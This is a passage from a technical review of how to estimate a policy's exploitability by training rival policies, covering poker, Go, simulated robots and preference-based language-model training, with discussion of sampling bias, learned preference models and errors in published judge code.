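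The learned rival's longer search helped most where local best response's assumption that the opponent will only call was a poor guide. In two-player limit hold'em, against an opponent that chooses actions at random, local best response recovered about 65 percent of the exact value and the learned rival recovered 90 percent. Against an opponent that always calls, where the assumption is exactly right, local best response did slightly better, recovering 99 percent to the learned rival's 97. In the no-limit game, the learned rival won 47.9 big blinds per hand from an opponent that mixes calls and raises equally, while the best published result for local best response was 24.4.

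The learned rival did less well against Slumbot, winning 1.26 big blinds per hand, much less than the 4.02 that local best response won when Lisý and Bowling made it call in the early rounds. Timbers and colleagues played against a reconstruction of the 2016 program, so the comparison may not be exact. They attribute the higher figure to poker-specific tuning and point out that their rival wins more than local best response does when the latter may bet in every round. That is a fair comparison of two general methods, but the larger bound is more useful for estimating how exploitable Slumbot is, even if it depends on tuning for poker.

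Training a rival also takes a lot of compute. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four more to train the network, for 100,000 training steps. A robot evaluator could add search in a similar way, using a simulator to try several actions before the rival chooses one, but that would multiply the compute needed for each of the rival's steps.

### Testing the rival on known gaps

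An evaluator can test how well a trained opponent measures the gap by training it against policies whose gap is known. If the opponent finds nearly all of that gap, its low score against a policy whose gap is unknown is more credible evidence that the policy is close to optimal. Timbers and colleagues ran this test in several games. The table shows the trained opponent's result as a percentage of the exact value.

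| Game | Random opponent | Opponent that always calls | Partly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98 | 99 | – |
| Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 4 to 6 cards | 95–97 | – | 96–100 |
| Scotland Yard, a pursuit game, on four small maps | 96–99 | – | 95–100 |
| Two-player limit hold'em | 90 | 97 | – |

The partly trained opponents come from 10 iterations of an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium. They are better tests than the simple opponents because their weaknesses vary from one situation to another. Timbers and colleagues note that the percentage of the gap recovered becomes unstable as training continues and the exact gap approaches zero. If the true gap is 0.002, an estimate that is 0.001 too low recovers only half of it, so the absolute error is more informative when the gap is this small.

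*AlphaExploitem* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to agents that learn to exploit weak poker players. It divides an agent's winnings by what the best response to the same opponent would win, and tracks this fraction during training. In small games such as Leduc poker, the fraction shows whether an agent's winnings are low because the opponent has little to exploit or because the agent has failed to exploit it.

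A trained opponent that beats simple players may not beat strong ones. In Go, the opponent that Timbers and colleagues trained won every game against a random player, but only 20 to 40 percent of its games when they first trained it against strong programs. Calibration should therefore include policies with small or subtle weaknesses.

For a task like Reacher, an evaluator could build such a policy deliberately. A policy that holds the arm still and half folded has a gap close to 1, because a rival can keep its own arm extended and slightly further counterclockwise. The evaluator could then take nine tenths of the stored trajectories from an optimal policy that traces the circle and one tenth from the motionless arm. The gap of this mixture is at most 0.1, because no rival can beat the optimal policy, or beat the motionless arm by more than 1. A rival that holds its arm extended at the right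 angle comes close to that limit, since it roughly ties with the optimal policy. If training a rival gives an estimate of only 0.02, it has missed most of a known weakness. The evaluator could vary the proportions to find how small a gap the method can detect.

Calibration matters much less if one of the upper bounds described earlier is close to the rival's margin. But in large tasks the simple bound is often loose, and verifying a better one requires checking it at every state.

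### Changing the budget, starting point and settings

The Go experiments show how much a better starting point can help. Timbers and colleagues evaluated two versions of AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with search and learns by playing itself. The opponent they trained won about 20 percent of its games against the first version and about 40 percent against the second. They concluded that the first version was less exploitable, although it won only 23 percent of its games against the second.

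These win rates are too low to support that conclusion. On the scale used here, and ignoring draws, they correspond to margins of −0.6 and −0.2. A copy of the program playing both colors equally often would win half its games against the original and score 0. Both rivals therefore did worse than a copy would, and neither score gives any information about the gap.

The researchers then trained the rival with a curriculum, starting against a version of AlphaZero that ran only one search simulation per move. They continued training the same network against versions with 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 simulations, and finally the full 800. The rival's win rate rose to around 90 percent, a margin of about 0.8, which revealed a very large weakness that the earlier rivals had missed.

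Robot policies usually have no search to reduce, but an evaluator could use earlier versions of the policy as easier opponents. The evaluator could also start the rival as an exact copy of the policy. The copy has a margin of zero, so an evaluator who keeps the best rival found during training should never have to report a clearly negative estimate. But starting from a copy can trap the rival near the policy's behavior, so it makes sense to also train other rivals from scratch.

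The rival's training settings matter too. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a learned attacker interferes with an agent's observations. The study trained six defended agents and tested each against 432 versions of one attack, each with different settings. The settings that worked best against one agent often failed against another, so the study tested every agent against a total of 2,328 attackers of three types. Some earlier studies had used 30 or 50. The result supports tuning the rival separately for each algorithm in a comparison, although these attackers do not compete in a preference game. Colaço Carr and colleagues used the same settings for all their rivals.

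Training several rivals and keeping the best also helps, since the maximum of several lower bounds is still a lower bound. The evaluator should choose the best rival with one set of runs and score it on another, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses three different learning algorithms to estimate exploitability in games with up to thousands of agents. The last 50 training iterations changed each result by less than 1 percent, and the two weaker learners recovered at least 94 percent of the value the strongest one found. This is good evidence that the training had settled, but weaker evidence that the rivals were close to the best response, since all three could have missed the same strategy.

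*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) trains a group of candidate rivals alongside the policy, which learns to reduce the margin of the best candidate. At first, one candidate sometimes dominated the others, which then received no training and never improved. Martin and Sandholm solved this by giving every candidate some training, weighted by its rank. With three candidates, the weights are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1.

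This approach avoids starting from scratch at every check. However, the policy has learned to resist these candidates, so their margins may be much smaller than the gap. An opponent that was not used to train the policy gives a fairer test.

### Reading the learning curve

Plotting the rival's score over the course of training gives an evaluator more information than the final score alone. If the curve is still rising, the rival needs more training. A flat curve is harder to interpret because a rival can settle on a poor strategy and improve only from another starting point, as the Go experiments showed.

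The curve also shows how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues trained their rival against a player that always folds and against a partly trained player. The two players' exact exploitabilities were almost equal, at 1 and 1.01, but the rival took longer to learn to exploit the partly trained player. This difference matters if real opponents have limited time to search for weaknesses.

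Changes in the score during a policy's training are ambiguous. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) froze Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, at several stages of training and trained separate rivals for each position at the table. The rivals earned an average of about 1.0 per round against the version from 10,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the same drop could occur if its later weaknesses were harder for this type of rival to learn. Starting some of the later rivals from the earlier, successful ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

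High scores are easier to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained PPO rivals against frozen Street Fighter agents. Against agents trained by ordinary PPO, the rivals won 96 percent of matches from one side of the screen and 91 percent from the other. Against agents from league training, which uses a varied population of opponents, they won 94 percent from both sides. These differences are within the reported margins of error, and the league agents did worse on one side, so the figures don't show that league training made the agents more robust, as the researchers suggest it can. They do show that both kinds of agent have large weaknesses, since the rivals' win rate exceeded their loss rate by at least about 0.8 from either side.

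A rival can expose such a weakness without being a strong player in general. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a trained opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, even though amateurs easily beat that opponent. Its win rate implies a margin of at least 0.94 over the version of KataGo it faced. Testing KataGo only against strong general players could have missed this weakness.

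## Errors from sampling, fixed opponents and learned preferences

No rival's true margin can exceed the gap, but an evaluator can only estimate that margin. The estimate tends to be too high if it comes from the runs that the rival trained on, or if the evaluator tests several rivals and reports the highest estimate. If the only opponents are a few existing models, the evaluator can miss a large gap. If a learned model replaces the judge, the estimate may reflect the model's mistakes instead of the policy's weaknesses.

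### Fitting the stored sample

A rival usually trains against a stored sample of the policy's behavior, and it can learn to exploit chance patterns in that sample. Suppose a policy plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, so its gap is zero. An evaluator stores 100 of its moves, which by chance are 40 rocks, 30 papers and 30 scissors. A rival trained on this sample learns to play paper, which has a margin of (40 − 30)/100 = 0.1 over the stored moves but zero over the policy. Over many random samples of 100 moves, the best reply's margin over the stored moves averages about 0.085. With 10,000 stored moves, the average is about 0.0085.

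The bias is upward for any policy. Let M̂(ρ, π) be the margin of a rival ρ over the stored sample of π. For a rival chosen in advance, M̂ is correct on average. But the rival that does best on the sample scores at least as well there as the true best response does, so

average of [max over ρ of M̂(ρ, π)] ≥ gap(π)

Incomplete training of the rival lowers the estimated gap, while chance patterns in the sample raise it, so the two errors can cancel. Suppose the true gap is 0.10, and a poorly trained rival has a true margin of 0.04 but gains another 0.06 from chance patterns. The evaluator would report the correct gap of 0.10, but only by coincidence.

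Scoring the rival on new runs removes the upward bias and leaves only the shortfall from training. The evaluated policy needs new runs too, because its original sample contains the chance patterns. In a small problem, an evaluator can also compute the exact best reply to the stored sample. On average, that reply's score is at least the gap when measured on the stored sample and at most the gap when measured on new runs. A neural network reliably gives only the lower bound, since it may not find the best reply even to the stored sample.

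Colaço Carr and colleagues trained each rival against 100 stored trajectories and do not describe a separate set of runs for scoring. This matters more when the policy varies more from run to run. If every run on Reacher sweeps evenly around the circle, each run shows almost all of the policy's behavior, and the rival has little to overfit.

Now suppose that each run instead holds the extended arm still at one random angle, with all angles equally likely. No rival can then gain from the angle criterion on average across all possible runs. But 100 stored runs contain only 100 different angles, even though they contain about 205,000 moments. On average, the fullest half of the circle contains about 60 of these angles. A rival that holds its arm where it beats that half gets a margin of about 0.2 on the angle criterion. This criterion has a weight of 0.7, so the estimate from the stored runs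 includes a gap of about 0.14 that does not exist. This bias could distort a comparison between algorithms if one produces policies that vary more from run to run.

### Choosing the luckiest rival

Training several rivals and reporting the highest score causes another upward bias, even if every score comes from new runs. Suppose the true gap is zero and an evaluator trains 20 rivals that each beat the policy half the time. The evaluator tests each rival in 100 independent comparisons that end in a win or a loss, so each measured margin (win rate minus loss rate) has a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the 20 margins is on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth, or about 0.19. The evaluator would then report that some rival beats the policy about 59 percent of the time.

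The table gives the average highest margin when all the rivals truly tie with the policy.

| Comparisons per rival | 5 rivals | 20 rivals | 100 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Adding comparisons reduces the bias much faster than adding rivals increases it. Keeping the best of many checkpoints of one rival also increases the bias, but by less, because neighboring checkpoints play alike and their scores rise and fall together if they face the same runs.

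Scoring the chosen rival once more on new runs removes this bias too.

### How many comparisons a small gap needs

The Hoeffding correction for n independent comparisons is √(6/n) at 95 percent confidence, so confirming a gap when the measured margin is 0.02 takes about 6/0.02² = 15,000 comparisons. With that many comparisons, the test will still miss a rival whose true margin is exactly 0.02 about half the time, because the measured margin is as likely to be below 0.02 as above it. Increasing the number to 60,000 reduces the correction to 0.01, and the test then detects such a rival at least 95 percent of the time.

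An evaluator who uses the same data to pick the best of 20 rivals and to calculate its bound has to allow for 20 chances of a lucky result. Dividing the 5 percent error rate among the rivals raises the correction to about √(12/n), so a measured margin of 0.02 requires about 30,000 comparisons per rival, or 600,000 in total. The evaluator can instead choose a rival using 100 comparisons each and then test only that one on 15,000 new comparisons, for a total of 17,000. The small first round may not pick the best rival, which can weaken the bound but does not invalidate it.

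The comparisons must also be independent. An evaluator with 100 runs of the policy and 100 runs of the rival can compare each policy run with each rival run and get 10,000 results, but these all depend on the same 200 runs, so the safe value of n is 100. Similarly, comparing several moments from the same run does not increase n, because those moments are not independent.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case, in which every comparison is a win or a loss. When the judge compares moments, the average margin between two long runs may vary much less. If its standard deviation is 0.1, a measured margin of 0.02 is significantly above zero after about 70 pairs of runs, using a normal approximation. An evaluator should therefore average the margins within each pair of runs, then measure how much these averages vary across pairs.

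### Win rates against fixed opponents

Researchers who train language models usually report how often the new model beats a few fixed baselines, and rarely train an opponent to beat it. Each result gives a lower bound on the gap, but the bound may be uninformative.

If an evaluator leaves option 2 out of the three-option example, the uniform policy appears to have no weakness. It beats option 1 in 51.7 percent of comparisons and option 3 in 53.3 percent, but its gap is 0.1. Win rates against options 1 and 3 also rank policies badly:

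| Policy | Average win rate against options 1 and 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always option 3 | 57.5% | 0.5 |
| Always option 2 | 57.5% | 0.2 |
| Uniform | 52.5% | 0.1 |
| Minimax winner | 50% | 0 |
| Always option 1 | 42.5% | 0.3 |

The minimax winner comes fourth because it ties with every option in this game and never exploits a weak one. The policy that always plays option 3 shares first place despite having the largest gap in the table.

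A policy's win rate against fixed opponents acts as a scalar reward, so it puts all policies in a single order. This order is sensible if preferences are close to transitive, but researchers often justify game-based training by arguing that preferences are not.

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a language model against a weighted mixture of its own earlier versions. They define a duality gap and say their goal is to minimize it. Their main results are scores on three benchmarks judged by GPT-5-mini. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure win rates against a baseline model's stored answers, and MT-Bench grades answers out of ten. On Arena-Hard, the new method won 52.3 percent of comparisons, and the best competing method won 48.0 percent.

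If we read these figures as plain win rates, the baseline's margin is about 0.04 over the competing method and about −0.05 over the new one. The first margin is a small lower bound on the competing method's gap, while the second is uninformative because it is negative. In the same test, GPT-5 won 98 percent of its comparisons with the baseline. It would very likely beat both nine-billion-parameter models by a wide margin, so their gaps are probably large if GPT-5 counts as a permitted rival. Wu and colleagues' duality gap would be smaller because it includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

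The reward model ArmoRM supplied all the training preferences for the version of the method that has a convergence guarantee. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that such models reduce several criteria to a single score, which rules out cycles between responses. The experiment shows that the method does well on standard benchmarks, but it therefore does not test how the method handles circular preferences.

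Huang and colleagues also report that their best model won 44.75 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for answer length, and 46.8 percent on Arena-Hard. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of training to image generators and also define the duality gap. Their main reported result is an improvement over existing training methods on "various metrics".

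Fixed benchmarks are useful because they take little compute and other researchers can repeat them. The judge can also be independent of the preferences used in training, as GPT-5-mini was for Wu and colleagues. Estimating the gap would require training another large model for every checkpoint. Matches between all the checkpoints in a study, such as those Zhou and colleagues ran, take less compute and give several lower bounds on each checkpoint's gap.

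Evaluators of language models can also use a rival that needs no training. It draws several responses from the evaluated model and submits the one that does best against a stored sample of the model's other responses. Suppose the judge ranks all responses to a prompt consistently and always picks the higher-ranked one. If the stored sample is large enough to identify the best of n responses, that response beats a single new one with probability n/(n + 1). With four responses the win rate is 80 percent, so the gap is at least 0.6. The figure would be smaller with a noisier judge or a model that nearly always gives the same answer. Even so, a language model can probably have a large gap while doing well against fixed baselines.

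### Average exploitability from comparison data

If the choice is among a short list of existing agents, an evaluator can check every rival without training any. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, do this for systems that choose which agent should handle a given prompt or task. A policy here is a set of probabilities over the K agents for each context x. With a complete table of margins A for each of n test contexts, the average exploitability is

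(1/n) × Σ over contexts of [max over agents j of Σ over agents k of A(j, k) × π(k | x)]

Computing the maximum takes only K checks per context, one for each agent. The rival may choose a different agent for each context, which makes it stronger than any single agent used throughout.

Real comparison data rarely covers every pair of agents in every context. Ma and colleagues therefore fit a model that predicts the missing margins, then correct its errors with the comparisons that they do have. If a pair had probability e of being in the data, the corrected value is

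prediction + (observed result − prediction)/e

for a pair in the data, and just the prediction for any other pair. In one of their experiments, the data contained 20 of the 45 possible pairs for each prompt, so 1/e is 2.25. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 0.2 when the true margin is 0.5. For pairs in the data, the corrected values average 0.2 + 2.25 × 0.3 = 0.875, and for the other pairs they stay at 0.2. The overall average is (20/45) × 0.875 + (25/45) × 0.2 = 0.5, which is correct although the prediction was wrong. A second model smooths these values across contexts, and a neural network learns to output a mixture with a small estimated gap in each context.

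Ma and colleagues calculated the final scores from complete tables collected for the test contexts, not from the fitted model. One experiment compared ten language models on 500 test prompts. In each comparison, the model with the higher benchmark score won, and two failures counted as a tie. When both models succeeded, three AI judges compared the answers in both orders. The other experiment compared five driving agents in 32 simulated road settings, using three artificial judges that weighted speed, lane position and safety differently.

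| Way of choosing agents | Average exploitability, language models | Average exploitability, driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mixture for each context | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Highest-scoring single agent for each context | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

An exploitability of 0.380 means that the best agent for each prompt beats the learned mixture 69 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Choosing by context helped, but most of the gap remained in the language-model experiment.

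Noise in the tables can also inflate these figures, because the formula takes a maximum separately for each context. Suppose ten models answer a prompt equally well and the judges decide every comparison by coin toss. Three judges each see every pair in both orders, which gives six verdicts per pair. A policy that always picks one model then has an average measured exploitability of about 0.59, although its true gap is zero. An even mixture of all ten models has about 0.20, because mixing averages out much of the noise. The measure would thus favor mixtures over single models even when they are equally good.

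The actual effect was certainly smaller, because the judges were not choosing at random and only about 41 percent of all the sampled pairs needed them. Ma and colleagues also treat the three judges' verdicts as the truth, so the verdicts contain no noise by definition. But the difference between 0.380 and 0.395 is weak evidence about a wider population of judges. The difference for the driving agents is better evidence that mixing helps, because it is larger and each margin averages over 64 starting positions and three judges.

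The measure covers only the listed agents. Even an exploitability of zero would not rule out that an eleventh model beats the mixture.

### When a learned model replaces the judge

Human comparisons are too slow and expensive to use at every training step, so researchers usually fit a preference model and use its margins instead. If the model is accurate enough everywhere, the estimated gap is accurate too. Suppose the model's margin M̂ differs from the judge's margin M by at most ε for every pair of outcomes. Then every rival's average margin changes by at most ε, and so does the largest of these averages:

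|gap under M̂ − gap under M| ≤ ε

A policy that no rival beats under the model therefore has a true gap of at most ε.

A model can fail this condition even if it always predicts the right winner. In the three-option example, the true margins around the circle are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose a model learns the same circle but gives every step a margin of 0.3. It predicts the majority's choice for every pair, but its minimax winner is the uniform policy, which has a true gap of 0.1. The largest error in the model's margins is 0.2, so the gap is within the bound.

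Some models cannot reach a small ε however much data they are given. A Bradley-Terry model calculates margins from differences in reward, and these differences must sum to zero around any cycle. In the same example, the model is therefore off by at least about 0.33 on at least one pair.

Huang and colleagues propose a model that avoids this limit. It gives each response y a reward r(y) and a list of numbers v(y), and scores a pair as

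s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)ᵀ W v(y′)

Here W is a fixed matrix whose entries change sign when its rows and columns are swapped. The rewards express a consistent ranking, and the last term can express cycles. For example, three responses with equal rewards can each score 0.87 against the next in a cycle, which gives each a 70 percent chance of beating the next. A fourth response with a reward 2 higher is favored over all three, because the cyclic term cannot exceed 1 in this example.

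Huang and colleagues test the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons it was not trained on. It was more accurate than models with only one of the two parts, by 1.23 percentage points in the example they highlight. This is useful evidence about ordinary responses, but it does not bound the error in an estimated gap.

Held-out accuracy is an average over the test data, but a rival can stay in situations where the model is wrong. Suppose a robot pose appears in 1 percent of held-out comparisons, and the judge always rejects it while the model always prefers it. If the model is right in every other comparison, its accuracy is 99 percent. A rival that always holds this pose has a margin of 1 according to the model and −1 according to the judge. The evaluator would report the largest possible gap even for a policy that no rival can beat.

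The size of this effect depends on how far the rival's behavior departs from the data. If the model's average absolute error on the data is δ, and no pair of outcomes is more than C times as common in matches between the rival and the policy as it is in the data, then

|M̂(ρ, π) − M(ρ, π)| ≤ C × δ

In the example, δ is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and C is 100, so the bound is 2, which equals the actual error. Training makes a large C more likely, because the rival earns reward for any behavior the model overrates.

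An evaluator can still get a valid lower bound by training the rival with the model and having the real judge score the result. With 600 comparisons, the Hoeffding correction is 0.1. Suppose the rival's margin is 0.6 according to the model and 0.3 according to the judge. The gap is then at least 0.2 with 95 percent confidence, however inaccurate the model is. The difference between 0.6 and 0.3 also suggests that the model overestimates the rival, and the new comparisons are good data for correcting it.

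### An experiment with learned preferences

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested whether their algorithms keep their advantage over SPO when preferences come from a learned model. For each task and algorithm, they took four steps:

1. Train a policy with the true margins, saving 500 trajectories spaced evenly over a million steps.
2. Draw 100,000 comparisons at random from these trajectories.
3. Fit three preference models to the comparisons.
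4. Train the algorithm on the task with the three models as its judge.

Hedged Policy Iteration learned significantly more efficiently than SPO on eight of the eleven tasks with known rewards, and HPI-Clip did so on seven. Each did significantly worse than SPO on one task. On Reacher and Walker2d with cyclic preferences, both algorithms again had confidence intervals entirely above SPO's.

Colaço Carr and colleagues do not say whether they trained and scored the rivals in the two cyclic tasks with the true margins or the learned ones. If they used the true margins, the results show that policies trained on learned preferences also do well by the real standard. Otherwise, the results show only that the algorithms do well in the game that the learned models define, where a policy could have a small measured gap because it has the same errors as the models.

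The design also made the preference models' task easier than usual. The comparisons came from a complete training run with the true judge, so they included the good behavior that the second run needed to find. At the default length, the 500 trajectories would cover nearly all of the million steps. In practice, engineers have no such run to draw on.

Each algorithm also trained its preference models on its own data. With the true margins, Hedged Policy Iteration had done better than SPO on the cyclic tasks, so its preference models were probably trained on more examples of good behavior. Part of its advantage in the second run may therefore come from better models rather than better learning. Training all the algorithms on one shared set of models would separate the two explanations.

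Averaging three models cancels some of their errors when those errors differ, but it does not remove mistakes that all three make. Such mistakes are likely for behavior that is missing from their shared data.

### Swapping the pair

An evaluator can easily detect one error without knowing the true preferences. M(A, B) must equal −M(B, A), so the evaluator can present each pair in both orders and add the two margins. A nonzero sum means the margins are inconsistent.

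A judge that is 5 percentage points too likely to pick the first item adds 0.1 to the margin in both orders, so the two margins sum to 0.2 instead of zero. If the evaluator always shows the rival first, the estimated gap is 0.1 too high. Ma and colleagues averaged the verdicts from both orders to reduce this bias, and forced their fitted margins to change sign when the pair is swapped. The formula in Huang and colleagues' model guarantees this sign change.

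Both precautions make the test pass automatically, so evaluators should run it on the raw verdicts. After averaging, a judge that always picks the first item would have a margin of zero for every pair, and every policy would appear to have no gap. A judge can pass the test and still be inaccurate.

The test finds a problem in the code that Colaço Carr and colleagues print for the Reacher judge. To compare two arm angles, the code calculates

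first angle + *angle*/2 − second angle

and takes the remainder after dividing by 2π. It prefers the first arm if the remainder is less than *theta*/2 or greater than 2π − *theta*/2. The printed code does not give values for the parameters *angle* and *theta*. If both are π, each position should beat the half of the circle on one side of it and lose to the other half.

Angles of −3 and 3 radians are only about 0.28 radians apart on the circle, and one should beat the other. The printed code prefers whichever comes first:

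| First angle | Second angle | Value before the remainder | Remainder from Python's fmod | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | −4.43 | −4.43 | First preferred |
| 3 | −3 | 7.57 | 1.29 | First preferred |

This happens because Python's fmod keeps the sign of a negative number. The remainder −4.43 is less than π/2, so the code ranks the first arm higher. Python's % operator would return 1.85, which lies between π/2 and 3π/2, so the code would correctly rank the second arm higher. If one arm also reaches farther out, the total margin is 1 when the arms are compared in one order and 0.4 in the other, but the two should add up to zero.

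With these parameter values, the error affects every pair of angles between −π and π that differ by more than π, which is a quarter of pairs chosen at random. A policy that traces the circle evenly would have an average margin of about 0.18 over itself. A rival that held its extended arm just above −π would win the angle comparison against almost every other position. Its margin over the circle-tracing policy would be about 0.7, although the correct gap is zero.

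The error is in the printed code, and these figures were calculated with both parameters set to π. The experiments may have used other values or a different version of the function, so the published results may not contain the error.

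## Checking an estimate against the policy's trajectories

A trained rival's margin over the evaluated policy depends on how well the rival learned, so researchers also plot the policy's own behavior, which doesn't depend on the rival. They work out from the preference rule what an optimal policy should do, sample runs from the evaluated policy, and check whether its behavior gets closer to the optimal behavior as the estimated gap falls.

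Published examples cover three simulated robots. The Ant plots come from Swamy and colleagues, and the other two sets from Colaço Carr and colleagues.

| Robot | What the judge compares | Expected optimal behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | Angle and distance from the origin at the end of a run | End points spread evenly around a circle |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | First joint's angle and fingertip's distance from the center, at every moment | The fingertip traces a circle |
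| Walker2d (two legs) | Whether height, speed or stability is dominant, at every moment | A third of the time in each class |

### From a preference rule to a picture

These expectations assume that the judge is symmetric, meaning that rotating both outcomes by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. Every angle then has the same average margin over a policy spread evenly around the circle. The average of these equal margins is the policy's margin over itself, which must be zero, so each of them is zero. No rival can therefore gain by its choice of angle, and the even spread is optimal as far as angles are concerned.

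The same reasoning applies to Walker2d, where each of the three classes beats one of the other two and loses to the other. Against a policy that spends a third of its time in each class, any class wins a third of its comparisons, loses a third and ties the rest.

This argument doesn't require solving the game, which makes it useful for robots. But it shows only that the even spread is optimal if some policy can produce it, and other behavior may be just as good.

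### Ant: a circle made by many policies

The judge for Ant compares runs only by the robot's final position. The angle criterion has a weight of 0.7, and under it a run loses to any run that ends up to 45 degrees in front of it. The distance criterion has a weight of 0.3 and favors the run that ends farther from the origin, unless both end more than 10 units away. Swamy and colleagues added the distance criterion because a robot near the origin can change its angle by barely moving, which made the angle difficult to control. They could not compute the exact minimax winner, so they used symmetry to predict an even spread of angles at some minimum distance from the origin.

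The paper's plot has one dot for every 100,000 training steps, marking where the robot ended an episode. The dots form a circle with a radius of about 10. The paper shows four of the ten training runs and reports the same trend in all ten.

Each dot comes from a different stage of training, so the circle describes training as a whole. At least two histories could produce it. The policy may have spread its end points evenly at every stage, or it may have ended nearly every run at one angle that moved around the circle as training went on. In the second case, each policy would have a gap of about 0.7, because a rival that ends slightly in front of it, at the same distance, wins every angle comparison. The mixture of all the policies would still be close to optimal.

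The order of the dots helps distinguish these explanations. Consecutive dots would be 90 degrees apart on average if every policy spread its end points evenly, but close together if the preferred angle moved slowly. Swamy and colleagues also plot the angle over the first 60 million training steps and describe the agent as "continuously sweeping out full circles". This sounds more like a moving angle, which self-play theory would lead us to expect, since its guarantee covers the average policy and single policies can cycle.

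The plot is therefore good evidence that the average behavior over training is close to the predicted behavior, but weak evidence about the policy that the practical algorithm returns, which is a single iterate. Running that policy a few hundred times and plotting the end points would test its behavior directly.

The printed code for the Ant judge also fails the test of swapping the pair. If its window is 45 degrees wide, it returns 1 in one order and 0.3 in the other for two runs that end at 0 and 90 degrees, both beyond the distance limit. These values add up to 1.3, but win probabilities should add up to 1 and margins to 0. Like the printed Reacher code, it mishandles negative remainders, so in almost every pair it prefers the run with the numerically smaller angle, even when the runs end far apart. Because the printed code doesn't treat all angles alike, the expected circle follows only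 from the rule that Swamy and colleagues describe. The experiments may have used a different version of the code. The gap of 0.7 above assumes a corrected rule, under which runs more than 45 degrees apart tie on angle.

### Reacher: which policy draws the circle

On Reacher, a single run can trace the whole circle because the judge compares moments and the arm can keep moving. Colaço Carr and colleagues plot the fingertip's position during training and report that it traces a large circle as the estimated gap shrinks.

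It is unclear which policies made these circles. To estimate the gap, the researchers sampled the policy that each algorithm would return at that point in training, but they describe the plotted runs only as samples "from each algorithm throughout training". For Hedged Policy Iteration and HPI-Clip, the returned policy comes from the imitation step, so it can behave differently from the policies it imitates.

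Suppose each policy in training swings the arm to its own preferred angle and holds it there. Together, their positions form a circle. A network trained to imitate them learns to keep still at each of these angles, but its training data contain conflicting actions near the starting position. It might end up holding the arm at one angle, with a gap of about 0.7 even if the arm is fully extended. A circle would rule this out only if it were drawn by the returned policy rather than the training policies. The problem hardly affects the plots for SPO, which had no imitation step.

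Even for the returned policy, a circle could appear because each run sweeps around it or because each run holds a different angle. If the angles are equally likely, both cases have the same average margins, so both can be optimal. Plotting each run in its own color would show which case it is, and so how many runs the evaluator needs for a reliable estimate.

### How uneven a circle can be

A drawn circle shows where the fingertip went, but the margin also depends on how long it stayed in each place. Combined with the plot, the fraction of time spent in each place can give an upper bound on the gap. The calculation here is derived for an ideal angular rule and is not a published result. Under this rule, the judge prefers whichever of two positions is behind the other by less than half a turn. Exact opposites tie, and swapping the two positions flips the sign of the preference. Reversing the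 direction of the preference would not change the bound.

A rival that holds its arm at one angle beats every position in the half-circle ahead of it and loses to every position in the half-circle behind it. If the policy spends a share p of its time in the half ahead, the rival's angular margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A rival that moves gets an average of such margins, so

angular gap ≤ 2 × (largest share of time in any half-circle) − 1

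where each half-circle includes one of its two end points. The bound should be nearly exact on Reacher, because a rival can swing its arm to the best angle and hold it there.

| Where the policy spends its time | Share in the fullest half-circle | Bound on the angular gap |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly around the circle | 50% | 0 |
| Around the full circle, but unevenly | 60% | 0.2 |
| At two opposite points, equally | 50% | 0 |
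| At three evenly spaced points, equally | 67% | 0.33 |
| At four evenly spaced points, equally | 50% | 0 |
| At one point | 100% | 1 |

Under this rule, the angular gap is zero exactly when the policy spends as much time in each arc as in the arc directly opposite it. Two opposite points are therefore optimal, while three evenly spaced points are not, even though the three look more like a circle. Colaço Carr and colleagues state that an optimal policy must trace a circle, which is too strong. A reader who expects a circle could reject an optimal policy because its plot shows two clusters.

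An arm that divides its time between two points has to travel between them. Suppose it spends 45 percent of its time at each point and 10 percent swinging between them along the same side. One half-circle then contains 55 percent of its time, and the angular gap can reach 0.1. If the arm instead always travels in the same direction at the same speed, it spends equal travel time on each side and the gap is zero.

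These results depend on the half-turn window. Under the corrected 45-degree rule for Ant, two opposite clusters have an angular gap of 0.5, because a rival just in front of one cluster beats it and ties with the other. Eight evenly spaced clusters would be optimal under that rule. The printed Reacher code doesn't specify its window's width, but only a half-turn window lets the angular preference flip sign for every pair, apart from ties.

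The judge's other criterion for Reacher is the fingertip's distance from the center. The total gap is at most 0.7 times the angular gap plus 0.3 times the distance gap. If the arm is always fully extended, no rival can win on distance, so the policy that spends 60 percent of its time in one half-circle has a total gap of at most 0.14. But the judge rewards any lead in distance, however small. If a policy traces a perfectly even circle with its arm very slightly bent, the circle looks almost the same as the optimal one, but the policy loses every distance comparison to a rival that keeps its arm straight, so its gap is 0.3.

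### Walker2d: a bound from three time shares

The code for the Walker2d judge scores height, speed and stability from 0 to 1 at each moment, and the highest score determines the moment's class. For example, a torso height of 1.0 scores 0 and a height of 1.3 scores 1. A robot that stands still and upright at a height of 1.2 scores 0.67 for height, 0 for speed and 1 for stability, so the moment counts as stable. If the robot leans by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, its stability score drops to 0.6, below its height score, and the moment counts as high.

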